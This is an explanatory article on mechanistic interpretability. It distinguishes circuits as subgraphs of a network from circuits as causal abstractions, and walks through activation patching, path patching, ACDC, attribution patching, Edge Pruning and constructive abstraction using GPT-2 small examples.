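# Two meanings of "circuit" in interpretability: subgraphs and causal abstractions

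## Networks as graphs, and the two things called a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Much of the work consists of finding "circuits", loosely defined as whatever inside the network produces one particular behaviour. This definition is ambiguous, and researchers use the word for two different kinds of thing, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

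Most English speakers would complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". So does GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that interpretability researchers often use as a test case. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain how the model does it. The "circuit" for IOI could mean 26 of the model's attention heads and the connections between them. It could also mean a short procedure that collects the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the name that remains.

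People call either of these the circuit. The list of parts is a subgraph of the network. The procedure is a separate, small model. It has a variable for "the repeated name", which appears nowhere in the network's code, and it describes GPT-2 small only if someone can match the network's internal states to that variable. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two when they present "a circuit that we claim implements this functionality". The heads are the circuit, and the procedure is what they claim the heads carry out. That claim could be false even if the 26 heads are enough to produce the right answers, because the heads might work in some way that the procedure misdescribes.

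### From transformer to graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, for each token position. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block, a small feed-forward network. Every head and MLP block reads from the residual stream and adds its output back in. Attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP blocks work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for what comes next.

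Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate through it. The arithmetic is simple. Write h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) for the summed outputs of that layer's heads, and M(ℓ) for the output of its MLP block. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, each layer computes

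h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

and therefore

h(ℓ) = h(0) + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ),

where h(0) encodes the input tokens and their positions. Whatever a late component reads is a plain sum of the input and everything that earlier components wrote. A researcher can therefore change one term of the sum, say the contribution of a single head in layer 3, and leave the other terms as they were.

This makes it natural to draw the network as a computational graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one node to another when the output of the first can reach the second. Because everything passes through the shared sum, every component has an edge to every later component. If the nodes of GPT-2 small are its 144 heads, its 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output, the graph has 158 nodes and 11,611 edges. But a head uses its input to form queries and keys, which determine the positions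 it reads from, and values, which determine what it copies. Drawing these three inputs separately gives 32,491 edges for the same network.

The researcher chooses the nodes of the graph in which a circuit is found. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, discuss the options: whole layers, attention heads, single neurons, groups of neurons, and directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Layers are few and easy to search, but each one does so many things that finding the right layer explains little. Neurons are more fine-grained, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Directions can be easier to interpret, but their weights are not part of the original network, so the researcher has to learn them, which effectively adds something to the graph. Wang and colleagues used one attention head at one token position as a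 node and did not intervene on the MLP blocks. In the circuit-discovery workflow in *MechRL* (2026), the researcher picks the behaviour, the performance measure and the granularity of the graph before removing any components. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of graph as a hypothesis that can turn out wrong.

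### Networks and procedures as causal models

Causal models put networks and procedures in a common format so that they can be compared. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that fixes the variable's value from the values of the others. These functions determine the graph, in which Y is a parent of X if changing Y while holding everything else fixed can change the value of X.

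A neural network meets this definition. Its variables are the activations, the numbers its components output on a given input, and its mechanisms are the calculations that the trained weights define. The causal model needs no probabilities because the same input always produces the same logits. Chance enters only afterwards, if the software samples the next token from the model's probabilities. Geiger and colleagues also point out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, an advantage over studying weather, brains or economies.

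*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) states that any program or algorithm can take the form of a causal model. For IOI, let A and B be the first two names in the sentence and C the third. A variable R, the repeated name, takes the value of C. The output O is whichever of A and B differs from R. In the example sentence, A is Mary and both B and C are John, so R is John and O is Mary.

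An intervention on a causal model overrides a mechanism by fixing a variable at a chosen value and recomputing everything downstream of it. In the little model, setting R to Mary without changing the sentence changes O to John. Intervening on R inside GPT-2 small is harder, because we first have to identify which activations, if any, represent R.

### Patching one run into another

The most informative overriding value usually comes from the network itself, running on a different input. In what Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, we run the model on a base input while fixing some of its variables to the values they take on a source input. Circuit researchers mostly call the same operation activation patching, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names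 for it.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the operation into three runs. On the IOI sentence they go like this:

1. The clean run. Give the model "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and save its activations.
2. The corrupted run. Change the last name, so that the sentence reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John".
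3. The patched run. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run.

If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", that head matters for choosing the name. Researchers commonly measure this movement with the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives Mary 15.0 and John 11.5, a difference of 3.5. The corrupted run gives Mary 11.5 and John 15.0, so the difference, still Mary minus John, is −3.5. The patched run gives Mary 12.9 and John 14.3, a difference of −1.4. Patching has recovered 2.1 of the 7.0 points between the corrupted and clean runs, so the normalised effect of the head is 2.1/7.0 = 0.3. A value of 1 would mean full recovery and 0 none.

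The model in this example still assigns "John" the higher probability after the patch, by odds of about four to one, so a researcher who looked only at its top answer would have missed the head. The logit difference is also incomplete, because it compares two names and ignores every other word. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 IOI sentences, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the average probability it gave to the right name was only 49%.

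Researchers can also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy network in which a component C is active only if A and B both are. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring either one is enough to recover the behaviour, and corrupting either one alone does no harm. Transformers contain arrangements like both of these, including backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. A claim that a head matters is therefore incomplete without the direction of the patch.

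It also has to come with the second input, since patching can only detect components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Changing the last name from John to Mary, as above, changes both the answer and its position, from the first name in the sentence to the second. If the corrupted sentence is instead "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", the answer is again John, but John now comes first, as Mary did in the clean sentence. Patching would detect a head that passes along only the answer's position when using the first corrupted sentence, but not when using this one.

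### Kinds of ablation

A researcher who wants only to remove a component's contribution can use ablation, which also requires choosing a replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and suggested that later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones, which would make zero an unusual input. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the set has to suit the question. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over such sentences would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

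Resample ablation replaces an activation with one from another input, which is mechanically the same as an interchange intervention. Another method creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the input tokens' vectors. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with swapping the name on the IOI task, and the two methods identified different sets of heads. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping the name.

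Researchers use these operations to test both kinds of "circuit", but they look for different results. To test a subgraph, they overwrite everything outside it and hope the answer stays "Mary". To test the procedure, they overwrite only the activations that supposedly hold the repeated name, using values from a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, and hope the answer changes to "John".

### How the word acquired its definition

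The term "circuit" was in use before the work on language models. In *Zoom In*, a study of an image classifier, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", made up of features and the weighted edges between them. They also wrote that one can "read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", so for them the subgraph and the algorithm went together. One of their circuits builds a curve detector, a neuron that responds to curves at a certain angle, out of simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The positive weights from the earlier detectors lie along the shape of the curve, and earlier detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron. Olah and colleagues also set such weights by hand, following their own account, and got something that behaved much like the original. Drawing the subgraph comes close to stating the algorithm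 when the nodes already have meanings and a person can inspect the weights.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers, starting with models of at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and compared their goal to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They also used "circuit" for two smaller things within each attention head. The "QK circuit" governs where the head attends, and the "OV circuit" governs how a token it attends to affects the output. Both are products of weight matrices. Wang and colleagues then used whole heads as nodes, and noted that their definition was coarser than that of Olah and colleagues. A graph with coarser nodes explains less by itself. The label "Layer 9, head 9" doesn't indicate what the head computes, so researchers need further experiments to find the algorithm.

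The subgraph wording has since become standard, though the details vary. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph, with components or features as nodes, that contributes to a behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) requires the subgraph to be sufficient for the behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, require it to be minimal, though Heimersheim and Nanda say researchers typically do not claim minimality. These are three different conditions, and none refers to an algorithm, yet Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the whole field as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". The mismatch also appears outside the literature, in the forum question *What is a circuit?*, which presents the subgraph definition alongside a rival understanding of circuits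 as sequences of operations on features.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) reserves "circuit" for the subgraph and calls the algorithm an "interpretation". It also distinguishes bottom-up from top-down research. Bottom-up researchers isolate a circuit and then try to say what it computes. Software can search for the subgraph, but assigning meanings to its parts takes a lot of manual effort. Top-down researchers propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Software can help align the two, but a person still has to think of the algorithm. *MechRL*, in which a trained agent does the pruning, is bottom-up and automates only the search, so what each component computes remains an open question.

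## The circuit as a subgraph of the network

A researcher can look for a subgraph circuit without knowing how the network performs the task, using only example prompts, a way to score the output, and a graph to prune. A top-down search needs the right algorithm in advance, which is hard to find, as Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues point out in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). If GPT-2 small does IOI in a way that nobody would think to propose, a search through its connections could still find the ones it uses.

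Another advantage is that a subgraph's nodes and edges are parts of the trained network, so researchers can start testing without first working out a translation between activations and concepts. Software can do the pruning, even in models with billions of parameters. Researchers can also run the subgraph on a prompt, with everything outside it ablated, and compare its answer with the full network's. They can then use the subgraph to decide where to edit the model. For example, *RESCUE* (2026) uses learned masks, a technique described below, to trace a language model's errors to a few connections and repair them.

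### A formal definition

A subgraph circuit assigns each edge e of the computational graph a number i(e), which is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Running the circuit takes a prompt x and a corrupted prompt x′. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define the run by changing what each node reads. A node v normally reads the sum of the outputs z(u) of all earlier nodes u. In the circuit it reads

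input to v = Σ [ i(e) · z(u) + (1 − i(e)) · z′(u) ],

where the sum covers every edge e from an earlier node u to v, and z′(u) is the output of u on the corrupted prompt. Edges in the circuit carry whatever u outputs during this run, and all other edges carry the corrupted value. If every i(e) is 1, this is the ordinary run on x. If every i(e) is 0, the output is that of the corrupted run.

Write G(x) for the full network's output and C(x, x′) for the circuit's. The subgraph is a circuit for the behaviour if

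average of D(G(x), C(x, x′)) ≤ ε

over the chosen pairs of prompts, where D measures how much two outputs differ and ε is the tolerance. D could be the gap between the two logit differences. It could also be the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The full network passes this test trivially, so researchers also ask for few edges. Hanna and colleagues look for the smallest subgraph that passes, while Bhaskar and colleagues fix the share of edges to remove and look for the subgraph with the lowest D.

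Wang and colleagues use a variant of this definition. Their IOI circuit is a set of nodes, and removing a node means removing all its outgoing edges. They use mean ablation, whereas Hanna and colleagues use values from a single corrupted prompt.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore 2^32,491 possible subgraphs, far too many to check. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) calls an assignment of a one or zero to each edge a "hard circuit" and notes that finding the best one is computationally intractable. Sun instead uses a "soft circuit", which gives each edge a real number: the change in performance when that edge alone is ablated. A soft circuit is much easier to compute, but it only scores the edges and doesn't select a part of the network to run. Many discovery methods combine the two. The typical pipeline scores every edge and then selects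 a subset, according to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, using path patching, a technique they introduced. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for everything downstream, so it measures the head's total influence. To draw an edge between two heads, a researcher needs to know how much influence travels along that connection alone.

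Path patching requires a sender and one or more receivers. The sender is an attention head. The receivers are the query, key or value inputs of some later heads, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. It also requires two sentences. The original is an ordinary IOI sentence, and the new one has the same template but three unrelated names. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on each sentence and save all activations.
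2. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the sender's output with its value from the new sentence. Freeze every other attention head at its value from the original sentence. Recompute the MLP blocks and layer normalisations as usual, and record what each receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the original sentence one last time, changing only the receivers' inputs to the recorded values. Let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

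This takes four forward passes, since the first step involves two. Freezing the other heads at their original values isolates the connection, because the sender can't influence the receiver through a head between them. Influence through MLP blocks still reaches the receiver, so an edge between two heads in the IOI circuit can include processing by the MLP blocks between them, which Wang and colleagues did not analyse separately.

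They averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A connection helps the model choose the right name if patching it lowers the logit difference, and hinders that choice if patching it raises the difference.

Wang and colleagues began their search at the output. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the number before the dot is the layer) greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. They then made the queries of the first three heads the receivers, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that influenced those queries. They continued in this way towards the input. After each round, they decided which inputs to trace next by looking at what the new heads attended to.

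Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of complete paths from input to output. They illustrate it with a network of two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

A = f0(x) + x
output = f1(A) + A

The output, written out in full, is f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own copy of the input lets a researcher replace one copy with a different input without affecting the others.

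Suppose f0 doubles its input and f1 triples its input. With an input of 1, the output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. If we switch only the path that runs through both layers to an input of 0, the output becomes 3 × (0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6, so this path contributes 6. Node patching would instead replace f0's output everywhere, reducing the final output to 3 × (0 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 4. The further loss of 2 is f0's direct contribution to the output, which node patching does not separate from its contribution through f1.

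Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the claim that a set of paths is important as a hypothesis. If it is right, running all the other paths on a different input will leave the output unchanged, so they measure how much the output changes on average. One of their tests concerns induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated sequence the way it continued before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 gives "athan" a high probability as the next token. The minimal explanation involves two attention heads. One, in an earlier layer, records which token came before each token, and a later "induction head" uses this record to find the token that followed "N" last time.

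The paths in this explanation are a real mechanism, but they accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss in a small model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Many first-layer heads also attend to the token at their own position, which gives the induction heads another source of information about that token. Including these routes, among other changes, raised the figure to 48.6%.

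### ACDC

Tracing paths by hand is slow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that researchers were following a common routine, and automated the part of it that removes connections. Their algorithm is called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. The user supplies a computational graph, a set of prompts with corrupted counterparts, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

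1. Start with a subgraph H that contains every edge.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Go to the next node in the list, and take its incoming edges one at a time. Remove the edge temporarily by giving it its corrupted value, and compute the KL divergence between the full network's predictions and those of H without the edge.
4. If the removal increased the KL divergence by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
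5. When there are no nodes left, return H.

Say τ is 0.05 and H currently has a KL divergence of 0.10 from the full network. If removing an edge raises this to 0.13, the increase is only 0.03, so the edge is removed. If removing the next edge would raise it from 0.13 to 0.20, the increase is more than τ, so that edge stays. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase. A higher τ gives a sparser circuit. The search works backwards because once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs can't affect the output through it, so all its incoming edges are removed too.

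The best-known result concerns a task called greater-than. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17, such as "18" or "19". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had recently worked out a circuit for this by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the handmade circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

In 2023 this was good evidence that software could do the pruning, but the same paper also reported weaknesses. On IOI, ACDC tended to miss the heads that make the correct name less likely, and recovered them only with very small thresholds. Performance varied a lot with the choice of metric, and in one case the order in which the algorithm tested a node's incoming edges changed the result. The handmade circuits are also an imperfect standard for comparison, since Conmy and colleagues expect them to contain some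 unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

When researchers applied ACDC to sentences in which GPT-2 small has to predict "he" or "she", the resulting subgraph ran through token positions that they hadn't expected to matter.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues found that it took more than five hours on 200 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, one of the smallest models researchers study. CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million edges and would therefore need 3.9 million passes.

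Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the trials with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), relies on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the final score would change if a particular activation changed very slightly. Training software already computes gradients for the whole network in one backward pass. EAP multiplies the gradient by the size of the change that patching would make:

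estimated effect of edge (u, v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (gradient of the score with respect to the input of v)

Scoring every edge takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass. The user then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

EAP approximates the effect by assuming that the score changes at a constant rate. If an activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient at the clean value is 0.1, EAP estimates an effect of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The true effect could be very different if the rate changes between 2 and 5. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching in a small model and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with EAP overstating effects by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering handmade circuits on two of three tasks. Recovering a circuit doesn't require accurate estimates, as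 long as the important edges rank near the top. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first to discard most of the graph, then using ACDC on the rest.

EAP has a worse problem when the gradient at the clean prompt is zero. It then gives the edge a score of zero, no matter how much patching would change the output. This also rules out KL divergence as the output metric. On the clean prompt, the unmodified network's KL divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero for every edge.

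Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring the importance of input tokens. EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The intermediate points are blends of the two prompts' token vectors, so they don't correspond to any text. In the example above, suppose the gradients at five such points are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0, ending at the clean prompt. EAP would use only the last and score the edge at zero, while EAP-IG would use the average, 0.2, and score it at 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Five points were enough in practice, so the method remains fast. It is still an approximation, because it follows a straight line between the two prompts and takes only a few samples along it.

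Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits preserved the network's behaviour as well as EAP's or better. The gap was especially large on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb such as "are". EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads EAP selected had no selected inputs, so they received only corrupted values. EAP also gave too low a score to the crucial edge from the input to the first MLP block, while EAP-IG scored it highly.

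EAP-IG didn't always match real patching. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both approximations levelled off at about 60% of the network's performance, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 80%. EAP-IG's estimates of effect sizes weren't consistently more accurate either. Its advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges more accurately.

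Researchers have continued to adjust the estimate. Relevance patching (RelP), which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses alongside EAP-IG, replaces the gradient with a signal designed to conserve total attribution from one layer to the next. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes.

### Judging edges together

A more basic objection, which applies even to perfect estimates, is that an edge's importance depends on which other edges are present. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes circuit discovery as keeping the edges whose ablation makes the model do worse. But in the version of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy network where component C needs only one of A and B, ablating either edge alone does no harm. A method that scores edges separately therefore gives both a score of zero and discards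 both, and C stops working.

ACDC partly avoids this because it tests each edge in the graph left by earlier removals. Once it has removed the edge from A, the edge from B becomes essential, so ACDC keeps it. But which of the two it keeps depends only on which it tests first, and ACDC never restores a removed edge, even if later removals make that edge valuable. Bhaskar and colleagues criticise EAP for ignoring whether other edges are present, and ACDC for failing to capture how edges interact. Hanna and colleagues concede that scoring edges separately may be less accurate than ACDC, even when the scores come from real patching rather than an approximation.

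Bhaskar and colleagues respond by optimising all the edges together, in a method called Edge Pruning. It starts from the formula that defines a circuit run, but lets each i(e), called a mask, take any value between 0 and 1. An edge with a mask of 0.7 delivers 70% of its current value plus 30% of its corrupted one. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent, the procedure normally used to train networks, adjusts the masks to minimise the KL divergence from the full network while meeting a target for how many edges to remove. At the end, masks above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

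In the example with A and B, lowering the mask on one edge makes the output more sensitive to the other, so the optimisation favours keeping at least one of them. The method is also approximate. During the search, the network processes blended values that will not occur in the finished circuit, rounding the masks can change the output, and gradient descent may not find the best solution. The method also uses more memory, because each node receives its own mixture of earlier outputs and the software has to store every mixture separately.

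Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, using a single H100 processor and removing about 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5 h 13 min | 0.92 | too slow | – |
| EAP | 21 s | 3.47 | 3 h 24 min | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 min | 0.25 | 51 min | 0.20 |

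Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so at this level of sparsity only Edge Pruning did better than guessing. This measure somewhat favours Edge Pruning, because Edge Pruning minimises KL divergence and EAP cannot use it. But Edge Pruning's circuits also had better logit differences.

These sentences came from 30 templates, and Edge Pruning's advantage was smaller when all the IOI sentences followed one template. It was then only competitive with the older methods at low sparsity, and slightly better when it had to remove more edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that judging edges locally may be good enough for simple tasks. The objection probably matters more as prompts become more varied, and most real uses of language models are more varied than IOI.

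However, optimising edges together does not give a complete account of the network. If A and B are redundant, optimising for fewer edges removes one of them. The resulting circuit is sufficient, but it omits a route that the network may use. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can match the network's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computations. Repeated searches may also return different subgraphs.

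### Methods in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 ACDC was mainly of historical interest, and researchers were choosing between gradient estimates and learned masks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that these two families did best at locating circuits on *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods. Later that year Arad and colleagues organised a competition on the same benchmark, and several of the strongest entries built on these methods. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP, and also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for learned masks. Another recomputed the scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between samples. It also selected edges with an optimisation program instead of adding them greedily, as is usual. A third returned to scoring whole paths from input to output.

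Researchers who simply need a circuit now often use EAP-IG. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), for instance, uses it to study how adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether the model refuses requests.

These methods, as described here, all depend on corrupted inputs, usually one for each prompt. Writing them is easy for IOI, where a researcher can swap a name and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this is much harder for natural text and multi-step tasks, and presents the difficulty as a reason to develop methods that need no corrupted prompt. For example, it is not obvious how to corrupt a long request for legal advice.

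### What a returned subgraph establishes

If one of these methods returns a subgraph for IOI, the researcher can claim that, on average over prompts like these, the network's output stays within the chosen tolerance when every edge outside the subgraph carries its corrupted value. This is narrower than saying that the subgraph is the part of GPT-2 small that does IOI.

A claim that a subgraph is the circuit depends on the type of ablation used to test it. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

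The choice of corrupted prompt also matters. Hanna and colleagues corrupt an IOI sentence by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Mueller and colleagues observe in their benchmark that replacing a name with a random one can turn the task into choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

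If a node u gives the same output on both prompts, then z(u) equals z′(u), and the formula for running a circuit gives the same result whether or not the node's edges are in the circuit. A search for a small subgraph will therefore remove them. But these edges may carry information that the network needs, for instance that the next word should be a name, and they still carry it after their "removal" because the corrupted prompt supplies the same information. The edges in the circuit are sufficient only to carry what distinguishes the prompt from its corrupted version, so they could not be expected to work alone if they were cut out of GPT-2 small.

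The claim is also limited to the prompts studied. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, because an approximation that works on one set of inputs often fails on another. They add that a good average can hide large errors on individual prompts, and that these errors may mean the network handles those prompts by a different mechanism.

A researcher who has found a circuit within these limits has still not explained what any node does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that localisation concerns which parts matter, not what they compute. Conmy and colleagues leave interpretation to a later stage, in which the researcher forms and tests hypotheses about each node. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) calls the lack of interpretations the major downside of automated methods.

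The 68 edges in the greater-than circuit show which heads and MLP blocks pass information to which others. They don't show whether the model compares two numbers or has memorised a list of plausible end years for each start year, because the same edges could be used for either. Hanna, Liu and Variengien needed separate experiments to find that early components respond to the start year and later ones raise the scores of the years after it.

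Subgraphs are harder to interpret in larger models, but they can be informative even without an interpretation. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to study how CodeLlama-13B evaluates Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and False". They found one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with worked examples. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges, less than 0.04% of the total, and came within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy. They shared 653 edges, about 1,700 times as many as expected by chance. With only these shared edges, the model reached 72.5% accuracy on the instruction prompts, compared with 82% for the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues concluded that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both cases. They also examined one small region of the circuit to learn how the mechanism evaluates an expression, but reached only a conjecture.

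## The circuit as a causal abstraction of the network

A language model that answers "17 + 25" with "42" might add the ones, carry a one and then add the tens. It might also have memorised the sum, or combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit. As with the greater-than task, a subgraph alone would not show which method the network uses. People who use "circuit" to mean a causal abstraction start instead from a claim about what the network computes. For them, the circuit is a high-level model, such as addition with carrying, together with an alignment that maps its variables to the activations that represent them.

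The argument for this reading is that an explanation should help people understand the network. Geiger and colleagues observe that in one sense we already have a complete causal account of any neural network, since we know its weights and can calculate every activation. This account doesn't provide that understanding, and a subgraph only shortens it. A procedure is more helpful because it describes how the network uses the information it has.

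A procedure also implies predictions that can turn out wrong. If the model carries a one, then removing the carry and changing nothing else should change its answer from 42 to 32. Comparing inputs with outputs can't test this. For example, the explanation method LIME fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around one input, so it gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, however different they are inside.

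The alignment can also handle a variable that no single neuron represents. Suppose a network stores a carry c and another number s in two neurons as h₁ = s + c and h₂ = s − c. On one input, c is 1 and s is 3, so the neurons have the values 4 and 2. On another, c is 0 and s is 5, so both neurons are 5. Copying h₁ from the second run into the first gives 5 and 2, which corresponds to c = 1.5 and s = 3.5. The patch has changed both quantities and set neither to its value in the second run. But c is always half the difference between the neurons, and s is half their sum. A researcher can therefore set c to 0 and keep s at 3 by setting both neurons to 3, which changes their difference but not their sum. A graph with one node per neuron has no node for the carry, so no selection of its nodes and edges could isolate it.

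### Constructive abstraction

In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced constructive abstraction, a formal standard for such claims. Atticus Geiger and others soon began applying the theory to neural networks. The version that Geiger and colleagues use compares a low-level causal model L, here the network, with a high-level causal model H, the proposed procedure.

They illustrate it with a puzzle about four shapes, arranged in two pairs. The answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does, and False otherwise. The procedure H has a variable Y₁ for whether the first pair matches, a variable Y₂ for whether the second pair matches, and an output Z, which is True if Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. L is a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The definition needs four symbols:

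- Π is a partition of the network's variables. It gives each high-level variable X its own cell, Π_X, which is a group of neurons that no other high-level variable shares. A leftover cell, Π_⊥, contains the neurons that stand for nothing in H. In the example, four neurons in the first hidden layer form the cell for Y₁, the other four form the cell for Y₂, and the later hidden layers are left over.
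- π is a set of functions, one for each high-level variable. The function π_X takes the values of the neurons in X's cell and returns a value of X. For Z, it compares the two output neurons and returns True if the one for "True" is higher.
- τ applies all these functions at once, so it turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of H.
- ω translates interventions. If i fixes the four neurons for Y₁ at values that π translates as False, then ω(i) sets Y₁ to False in H.

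H is a constructive abstraction of L under this alignment if

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω can translate. L_i is the network with the intervention in place, and Solve gives the values that all the variables have once the model has run. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the procedure. Both routes have to give the same answer. (Causal scrubbing, another test of a proposed procedure, intervenes only in the network.)

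In the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. In the source input square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the first pair doesn't match. If we give Y₁ its value from the source, neither pair counts as matching, and H's output changes to True. The network's output should also change to True when we give its four neurons for Y₁ their values from the source.

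Some interventions on the network have no counterpart in H. For example, fixing two of the four neurons for Y₁ may not determine the value of Y₁. For an intervention i on the network, ω(i) is defined only if the network states compatible with i translate into exactly the high-level states compatible with some intervention on H.

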